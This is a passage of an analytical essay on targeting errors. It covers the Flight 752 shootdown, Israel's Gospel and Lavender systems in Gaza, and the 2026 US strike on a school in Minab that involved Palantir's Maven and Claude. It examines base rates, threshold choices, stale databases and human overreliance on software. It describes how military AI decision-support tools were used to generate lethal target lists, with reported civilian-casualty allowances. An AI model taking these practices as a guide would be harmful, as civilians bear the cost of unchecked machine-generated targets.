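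The two accounts also differ over the failed call. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked it. Canada found no evidence of jamming, considered overload more likely, and could not confirm that the operator had called at all.

The misalignment also does not fully explain the mistake. It changed the target's apparent direction but should not have affected its apparent speed or climb, and a climbing airliner ought to look different from an incoming cruise missile. It is unclear how different it looked to the operator, since such displays typically show an unidentified object only as an icon.

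The most serious disagreement is about Iran's decision to leave its airspace open. Iran's military judged the risk of misidentifying aircraft leaving Tehran to be low, so airliners kept flying and their crews received no warning. Canada calls that assessment severely flawed. Canada has the better argument here, because the assessment did not allow for errors by missile operators, the main danger.

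Canada was not a neutral investigator, because it had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and wanted compensation. It also relied partly on classified intelligence. But only Iran has full access to the witnesses and the launcher's records, and its final report excluded the military's conduct from the investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot check Iran's account of the crew's actions.

### What would carry over to machine learning

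The Patriot and the Tor were automated systems that followed programmed rules and did not depend on machine learning, although *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot losses and Flight 752 as part of the debate on autonomous weapons. Because the rules were fixed, investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. This would be harder with a system that had learned from examples. Such a system could still mistake an aircraft for a missile if its developers trained it on missiles from all over the world and set a low threshold for reporting one.

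Machine learning might have rejected the false ballistic missile track, or distinguished a climbing airliner from a cruise missile. But the tactical director still would not have known what an order to make the launchers ready would do. Any software would also get an aircraft's direction wrong if the launcher was misaligned, and a classifier can't use a flight clearance it never receives. Crews trained to trust the system would have at least as much reason to trust a more accurate one.

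### Why neither war widened

The Patriots hit aircraft from their own side, so neither Britain nor the United States had any reason to treat the Tornado's loss as an attack. The two countries investigated it in parallel and shared their findings. The losses affected the campaign by taking the Patriots largely out of action, but we can learn little from these cases about how an enemy would have responded.

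Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner over its own territory, and 146 of the 176 people aboard had shown Iranian travel documents at the airport. For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit it, and a military spokesman dismissed the reports as American "psychological warfare". Iran then admitted responsibility. Canada made legal demands, and its Prime Minister accused Iran of violating international law. The United States did not strike Iran in return for Iran's attack on the bases, but it is hard to tell whether the loss of the airliner influenced that.

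The risk of escalation probably depended a great deal on who was hit. According to the Government of Canada, Iran and the United States came to the brink of open hostilities in June 2019 after Iran deliberately shot down an American drone, even though it had no crew. Mistakenly shooting down a crewed American aircraft on 8 January would have been far more dangerous. The risk also depended on which unit received the false reports of cruise missiles. The launcher that shot down Flight 752 could hit only airborne targets within about 16 kilometres. If the same reports had persuaded commanders to launch more ballistic missiles at American bases, the error could have widened the conflict directly.

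## Software that proposed targets in Gaza

The Patriot and Tor crews had to decide in about a minute because they thought a missile was coming. The Israeli officers who chose bombing targets in Gaza from October 2023 seldom faced such a threat, and the pressure to hurry came mainly from their own side. Hamas-led militants had killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October and abducted 240. In the bombing campaign that followed, the Israeli military used decision-support systems to propose which buildings and people to attack, and when. Much of the public evidence about these systems comes from anonymous officers, and the military disputes it.

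### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches surveillance data for buildings and other structures to recommend as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Journalists have reported that these targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). According to current and former intelligence analysts, the army attacks power targets, which are large civilian structures, to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The military says that the Gospel finds enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties (OPB, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, 2023).

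After the Gaza fighting of May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's data included examples of targets but none of the things that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded that intelligence. Software trained this way learns what a target looks like, but little about how to distinguish it from something similar and harmless.

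Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works. The organization also warns that phone location is not precise enough to show that a particular person is in a particular house.

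None of the three is an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack.

### How Lavender rates a person

Two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed Lavender in April 2024. Yuval Abraham's article *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war.

Developers start with a set of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and the unknown militants the army wants to find. Using a method called positive-unlabelled learning, the software looks for characteristics that the known militants share and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their legal study of Lavender, lists phone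 locations, video footage, payments and family relations among the data. Almost every resident of Gaza receives a score from 1 to 100.

The unlabelled group contains no confirmed civilians, so developers can't simply count how many civilians the software wrongly flags. Somebody has to investigate a sample of its results.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine much like Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Outsiders don't know whether Lavender uses these. If it does, the war would have made the last two much less informative. Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on 13 October 2023, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war.

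The examples of known militants may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. It included data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Because the software searches for people who communicate like those in its examples, mislabelling one person can lead it to mislabel others.

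Officers set the last input, the threshold score above which a person became a potential target. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The length of the list therefore depended heavily on a number that officers could change from day to day. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system returned police officers and civil defence staff.

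### The officers' account and the army's

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people at its peak, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure it was a man, since the military wings have no women. That check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but even an alert officer would have missed one given to his son or brother, because the check covered only the target's sex. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

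One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 12 days for 50 officers working ten hours a day. That is a lot of work, but possible for an army at war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipping precautions.

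Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army usually struck junior militants at home, at night, with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones. Sometimes the target had left by the time the bomb fell.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its statement to the Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that the military uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. The statement describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people officers may attack. It says that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each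 strike individually. The military also "outright rejects" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The military's denial that it uses software to make predictions is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200. The talk described a tool that uses machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and rates people by their likely association with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The military's denial about checking is easier to reconcile with the officers' account, because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did.

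All six officers are anonymous, and some claims come from only one or two of them. They also disagree about timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said that automatic approval of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war and that the lists grew after that. Officers in different units may have seen different things, or some may have misremembered. The claim that officers hardly checked the names is better supported than any estimate of how many people died as a result.

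*NAZA*, a 2026 film by Abraham and Rachel Szor, is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on further testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many as in the 2024 investigation, but Abraham worked on both, so they are not fully independent. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that on 1 October the military denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the results of strikes.

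In the opinion piece *NAZA's allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) argues that the film treats part of the targeting process as the whole. Grobman says intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to decisions that commanders made. That is true of any decision-support system, and an intelligence officer may well not see what happens further up the chain of command. But this argument rebuts the officers' claims only if the commanders had the time and information to reject a wrong name.

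Israeli drones over Gaza also carried software that detected and classified targets in real time from the drones' own sensors, according to internal documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026. This suggests that machine classification went well beyond the Gospel and Lavender. It is still not possible to say how often any of these systems was wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

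### A small error rate in a large population

A system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a target list on which about half the people are not fighters. In an invented example, a territory has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and the system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the other men. Its list would contain 27,000 fighters and 23,500 men who are not fighters.

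It therefore flags 27,000 fighters (90% of 30,000) and 23,500 others (5% of 470,000). Only about 53% of the men on the list are fighters. The general formula is:

share of the list who are fighters = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of fighters among all the men; d is the share of fighters the system detects; and f is the share of other men it wrongly flags. With the invented figures, this gives 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.047), or about 0.53. If half of the men were fighters, the same system would produce a list that was 95% correct. The base rate here corresponds to the probability of an attack when officers judge a missile warning.

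Changing the threshold changes both d and f. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also flags more people who are not fighters. The table gives plausible results for a higher and a lower threshold, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 18,000 | 2,350 | 88% |
| Original (finds 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 27,000 | 23,500 | 53% |
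| Lower (finds 95%, wrongly flags 10%) | 28,500 | 47,000 | 38% |

Moving to the lower threshold adds 25,000 names, of which 1,500, or 6%, are fighters. Picking men at random from the whole population would yield the same share. An officer who lowers the threshold because the day's targets have run out will get plenty of new names, but the men named will be much less likely to be fighters than those already listed.

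The 10% error share that officers reported for Lavender is the share of the list that was wrong, because staff drew their sample from people whom the system had already selected. It corresponds to the 47% of wrong names at the original threshold in the example, not to the 5% of other men whom the system flags. The 10% already reflects the base rate, so applying the base rate again would count it twice. For the invented list to be 90% correct while still finding 27,000 fighters, the system could flag no more than 3,000 of the other 470,000 men, or about 0.6%.

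Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, so the Lieber Institute writes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. If the sample was representative of the full list, this is a reasonable estimate of wrong listings, but not of deaths, because nobody has shown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

The true share of wrong names could easily have been higher than 10%. With 400 names in the sample, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than three percentage points, so the sample's size is not the main problem. But the sample tested the list at only one threshold, and B. said that officers later used lower ones. The result also depended on the definition of a militant. The staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, so a checker who counted a civil defence worker as affiliated would have marked a wrong name as correct. And if a militant gave his phone away after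 the check, his listing would still look correct while "Where's Daddy?" followed somebody else.

Wrong names probably account for only a small part of the civilian deaths in these strikes. Suppose the army bombs the homes of 100 listed men, ten of them listed by mistake, and each bomb kills the listed man and ten other people. The strikes kill 90 militants, ten wrongly listed men and 1,000 others. A perfect list would spare the ten men and the 100 people killed with them, provided the army did not bomb other homes instead. The other 900 people would still die, as the reported rules allowed.

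In an earlier investigation by +972 and Local Call, excerpted in Longreads (2023), one source said of civilian deaths in bombed homes that "everything is intentional" and that the army knew how many people were in each home. Abraham's later sources disputed that the army knew this. They said that software miscounted the residents and that officers hardly counted them at all in the first week.

### Did software end the shortage of targets?

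In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until 2023, said analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new targeting division, which used the Gospel, produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. But according to one set of figures, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that fighting came from the Gospel. Either Kochavi's figure included targets that people had found, or Israel did not strike most of the targets the software proposed.

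In the +972 essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the shortage of targets mattered in 2023. The essay cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

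Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended to bomb heavily and that AI gave them the means to do it. The account of the meeting supports both points. Netanyahu wanted heavier bombing before the targets existed, and the requirement for approved targets was limiting what the army could bomb.

The dates complicate the argument for Lavender in particular. The army struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days, but averaged about 430 a day over the first 35. The bombing was fastest well before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The first strikes probably used up targets that staff had prepared before the war, some of them perhaps with the Gospel. At 750 a day, a stock of fewer than 5,000 would have lasted less than a week. Software probably did more to keep the bombing going than to start it.

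Without the software, the army could have assigned more analysts, but they work slowly. It could have attacked the same places twice, as it reportedly did in earlier wars when targets ran short, but repeated strikes on rubble achieve little. It could also have dropped the requirement for individual targets, as Netanyahu seemed to want, but abandoning targets altogether would have been plainly illegal. Lavender let officers meet the demand for targets while keeping the requirement, at least on paper.

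There is a stronger case, though, that political and command choices drove the scale of the bombing, because several of those choices changed the bombing while the software stayed the same. Before the war, the army allowed only senior commanders to be targeted in their homes. After 7 October it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, and the officers say it needed software to find tens of thousands of junior members only after that change. Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, likewise says the army used the Gospel alongside looser rules on which buildings it could bomb and how many civilians it could kill.

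According to B., the army cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each junior militant from 15 to five after the first week. This "made it really difficult for us to attack", B. said, because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. The list of names was no shorter when the army raised the number again.

The officers also said that the army later stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to attack at home, although Lavender could still have supplied names. They mentioned American pressure, the need to save bombs, and that most people had fled their homes, many of which were already in ruins. So the large supply of targets made heavy bombing possible but not inevitable.

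The supply of targets and the demand for them still influenced each other. One officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and, without orders from a superior, added about 1,200 names to the tracking software. The officer later called it "a serious decision" and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. Slow periods meant fewer strikes when an army had to investigate each target for days, but a long list let a relatively junior officer respond by adding targets. The American use of the Maven system in Iran raises the same possibility.

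Israel chose to attack more people in more places, and the software made that choice easier to carry out. In RAND's terms the escalation was vertical and deliberate, even where names on the list were wrong. This kind of escalation can happen without the enemy misreading anything, unlike the escalation that followed the mistaken bombing of London in 1940.

No one knows whether any particular wrong listing changed the course of the war. An effect would be hard to detect, since the two sides were already fighting intensely and people in a bombed street could rarely tell a mistaken strike from an intended one. B. expects Hamas to recruit more easily in ten years' time because of the bereaved families, but that would follow from all the deaths, not just the mistaken ones. Fear of a wider war may have limited the bombing. E. said the army stopped attacking junior militants at home mainly because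 it wanted to keep enough bombs for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

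## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

American missiles hit a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while it was in session on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. The school was already in American records, which listed the building as part of a naval base, whereas in Gaza the Israeli military used software to find targets it had not known about.

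Most of the dead were children, but reports differ on the total. Amnesty International reports 156 dead, more than 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an Iranian official figure of at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 people in all, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The figures around 157 are probably the most reliable because they come from three bodies outside the two governments, although all three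 may have used some of the same lists of names.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Airwars counts at least two, which hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that two hit the school and its grounds. That article summarises a Bloomberg investigation for a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports three. According to the same analysis, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and telephoned their parents before the second missile hit that room. If so, it matters whether anyone could still have diverted the later missiles, but investigators have not published an answer.

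### An entry nobody corrected

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard Corps navy compound. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school painted its walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows the playground markings. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school also had a web presence and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

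The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the Pentagon's target database, still classed the building as military. The agency's record was ten years out of date, the same kind of error as in the invented warehouse example. Officers at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders, and staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asks why the military kept revalidating the school as a target after an analyst had raised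 concerns. The letter relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

MIDB, the database at the centre of this case, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Target data was also old in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some records were 10 or 20 years old.

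Old satellite images cannot fully explain the strike, though they are part of the usual explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the school had already been behind its own walls for at least two years. A reviewer with that picture could have seen a sports field, and the analyst who wrote the note evidently saw something similar. Albergotti's sources say that officials failed to recognise subtle changes, and that a reviewer who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason for doubt. If each reviewer looked at the same picture and already believed the label, several reviews were only slightly more likely than one to catch the error.

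CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings appeared within the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. Two anonymous sources told CNN that commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, commanders overrode these warnings, whereas the military missed the 2019 note because it was in the wrong system.

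### Who could have checked, and when

The Americans had about seven years after the analyst's note to catch the mistake, while air defence crews had only seconds or minutes to catch theirs. The United States also chose when to start the war. A naval base does not move, so it was what the military calls a deliberate target, one that staff select and study in advance. Albergotti's sources think it probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers reviewed the list, but they would have worked from the same wrong label.

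Commanders could ask the intelligence agencies to vet targets, an optional step meant to catch this kind of error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Either a commander skipped it, or the agencies vetted the school and approved it as a military site.

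Reviewers are also supposed to check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. This comparison would have suited Minab well, but someone had to be suspicious first to request it. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff might also have caught the mistake if most of them had still been in their jobs. The Pentagon hired about 166 of them after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, according to Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut these staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report.

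If it takes half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and look it up on a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over a working week, but one person would need more than 12 weeks. Before the cut, the team might not have checked every target, and a hurried reviewer can miss a painted playground. But after the cut, the team could not have finished even this simple check before the opening day unless it had started in early December.

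The shortage of targeting staff began before Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the programme from which today's targeting software developed, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

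### What Maven does

Google designed the original Project Maven to help analysts search huge amounts of drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over the work. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on a digital map. It uses more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in an interview with GZERO Media (2026).

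A planner can use Maven to plan a strike on a point on the map in a single program. The system can suggest targets and help rank them and match each one with weapons and fuel. Staff select options by clicking and dragging, and a commander formally approves the attack.

Maven contains more than one kind of AI, including computer-vision models that search images for objects such as vehicles. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and newer models may do considerably better. The figures have little bearing on Minab, where the difficulty was knowing what a building was for. A vision model could have located the building correctly without fixing its wrong label.

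The language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti describes a narrower job, in which Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents for Maven. Defense One (2026) treats Claude as one part of the larger system and rejects the idea that a Claude-based system was running operations. The narrower description is more specific, and under it Maven could still have proposed targets based partly on Claude's summaries. No published account establishes whether Claude ever processed a document about the Minab site. An accurate summary of the DIA's file would have described a naval base.

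Speed is easier to document than the division of labour. Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day (one every 86 seconds) before it included language models, and 5,000 a day (one every 17 seconds) with them. On these figures, Maven without Claude could nearly have kept up with the first day's pace of just over 1,000 targets. The bottleneck was probably the number of people available to examine the results.

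Staff had prepared many of the targets long before, so the pressure came at the final stage. According to Erfan, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. They used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on file for Minab, but it did not.

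Staff who believed that the software checked a record's age would take the absence of a warning as mild reassurance that the record was up to date. If the software was not designed to check this, the absence of a warning was not evidence that the record was current.

### Human error or reliance on AI

People suspected AI within days, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public over military uses of Claude. In an article for the news outlet Semafor on 18 March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can take in far more information than the existing human-led process, and that even an internet search might have prevented the disaster. A week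 before the article, unnamed officials had similarly told the New York Times that the strike was "human error in wartime".

One weakness in Albergotti's argument is that Maven was in use during the campaign and the school was still hit. The military had not necessarily set up the AI to find everything it could have found with the right question and the right data. The argument shows that the software did not invent the target, but it does not settle whether people relied on it too heavily.

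Crootof, a law professor writing in Lawfare in April, blames the Pentagon's decision process. Crootof argues that whether AI was involved matters little, because the department had abandoned the practices that would have caught the mistake. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Armed forces made those mistakes without today's targeting software. Still, Crootof warns that AI adds overconfidence and lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale.

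The 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no language model, supports this view. Just Security cites it as another strike that reportedly resulted from outdated information, in that case a map.

The official explanation later included overreliance on AI, if Bloomberg's September report is accurate. The report cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and also listed flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon "blames AI", therefore overstates the findings. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Klare had written in May that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

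This seems to contradict the account that people compiled the list over decades, but both may be true. Maven could have drawn the site from the old database and recommended it for the opening strikes. In that case people made the original error, and the software helped move it from the database to the strike list. Just Security suggests that such a tool might have "laundered" the old classification by making it look more analytically certain than it was. This is plausible, but the public evidence does not show that anyone at Central Command trusted the Minab entry more because Maven displayed it.

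Palantir denies responsibility. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be describing its product correctly, but some users thought the product did identify such deficiencies. The DIA cited the thorough analysis of its assigned analysts and did not directly address the flaws in the database.

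If the database entry had been correct, the school would have come off the target list, and Maven would presumably have had no reason to recommend it. Without Maven, the wrong entry could still have led to the strike, since the United States had been attacking targets from such lists for decades. But a strike on the first day would have been less likely, because staff working by hand could not have prepared so many targets at once and might have checked each one more carefully. The outdated record was therefore the main cause, and fast software with too few people around it made the record more dangerous. The Pentagon's full report could change how much importance the software and staffing are given, particularly if it contains a log of what Maven displayed and who saw it.

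David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that a human had probably made the final decision. He is very likely right, and American doctrine requires a human to make it. But a person who approved a site marked as a naval base, from a list of hundreds, could have learned about the school only from the file.

### An investigation without a report

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. President Trump nonetheless suggested on 9 March that Iran itself might have fired the missile, saying that the Tomahawk was sold to other countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that only a handful of American allies have Tomahawks and that Iran does not. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

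On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). CNN later reported that an investigating officer from outside the command had submitted findings in April. Trump told Fox News in the summer that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In late October the Pentagon still had not published the findings.

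The armed forces also missed a chance to learn from the strike while the war continued. After an attack they normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab by early July, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews. One American official disputed the criticism, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Even if that is right, commanders choosing new targets in Iran could not use the investigators' findings.

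The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave the harshest judgement in September. According to Anzalone's (2026) *UN Report*, an article for the news site Antiwar.com, the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building, and rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission was also critical of Tehran, which it accused of crimes against humanity in the same report, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

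The mission's conclusion that the building was hit "intentionally" rules out a stray missile, but it does not by itself show that anyone knew children were inside. The reported coordinates are consistent with someone aiming at the building on purpose while believing it was something else.

A Just Security article written when only the preliminary findings were known argued that the strike probably broke the duty to verify targets but fell short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. In its view, a commander would be hard to hold liable without evidence of a specific warning about the misclassification, and a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic because it does not require proof of intent to hit a school. CNN's report of ignored alerts makes the commanders' position worse, but an alert that a file is old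 is less specific than a note that the building is a school, and nobody has yet shown that the note reached them.

### Whether more AI checking would help

The Pentagon did not slow its adoption of Maven after the strike. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the system a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, in a memo that became public on 21 March. According to CSIS, Feinberg also ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office that month to take over oversight of the whole system. The office had previously shared oversight with the agency responsible for satellite intelligence.

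Palantir later added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag errors that people have missed. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts also want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

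A comparison with outside sources would probably have caught the error at Minab. The school appeared in business listings and commercial images, both independent of the DIA's database. Software is well suited to this repetitive work. A second review of the DIA's own file would have helped much less, because the file gave no hint of a school unless somebody had first connected it to the tool that held the 2019 note. Connecting the databases is a separate fix that AI used later in the process cannot replace.

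A hypothetical example shows roughly how much an automatic check could help. Planners have 1,000 targets, ten of them wrongly listed. The check catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 correctly listed targets.

- It produces 108 warnings, of which 9 are right and 99 are wrong.
- At half an hour each, staff can examine the warnings in 54 hours. Examining the whole list would take 500.
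- One wrong target gets through without a warning.

This check is much better than none, and it would make verification feasible for a small staff. But 11 of every 12 warnings are false. A commander under orders to produce targets quickly will notice that the warnings are usually wrong and may approve the list unchanged, leaving all ten wrong targets on it. According to CNN, commanders had already done something similar before 28 February, going ahead despite warnings that the platform displayed.

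After an AI check has cleared the tenth target, staff may be more confident in it than they were before. They have some reason to be, since the check did remove most of the errors, but they would be wrong to treat the target as verified. At Minab, people were apparently reassured by a check that nobody was doing. People will trust a real check more, so its misses will be harder to notice.

More AI checking therefore helps with information that nobody had looked up, but it does little about commanders who have the warning and proceed. A rule that keeps a flagged target off the list until a named person has resolved the doubt could do more about them. The rule would delay some legitimate strikes, which could be dangerous if the target were a missile launcher about to fire. It is hard to see what harm a delay would have done when the target was a fixed naval base and the attacker had picked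 the day.

### The effect on the war

There is no good evidence that the strike changed what Iran did. Iran retaliated across the region, but it had been under heavy attack since that morning and had ample reason to retaliate even without the school strike. In a statement on 4 March, reported by TimesLIVE (2026), the UN mission described the retaliation as following the American and Israeli attacks as a whole, and separately expressed shock at the school strike.

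The children's deaths may have led Iran's leaders to choose harsher targets or resist a settlement longer. Showing this would require records of their decisions, or at least a change in Iran's conduct after the news from Minab that the rest of the bombing could not explain. No such records or change in conduct are publicly known. The strike was accidental in RAND's sense if nobody in authority meant to hit a school, but it is unknown whether it also caused escalation.

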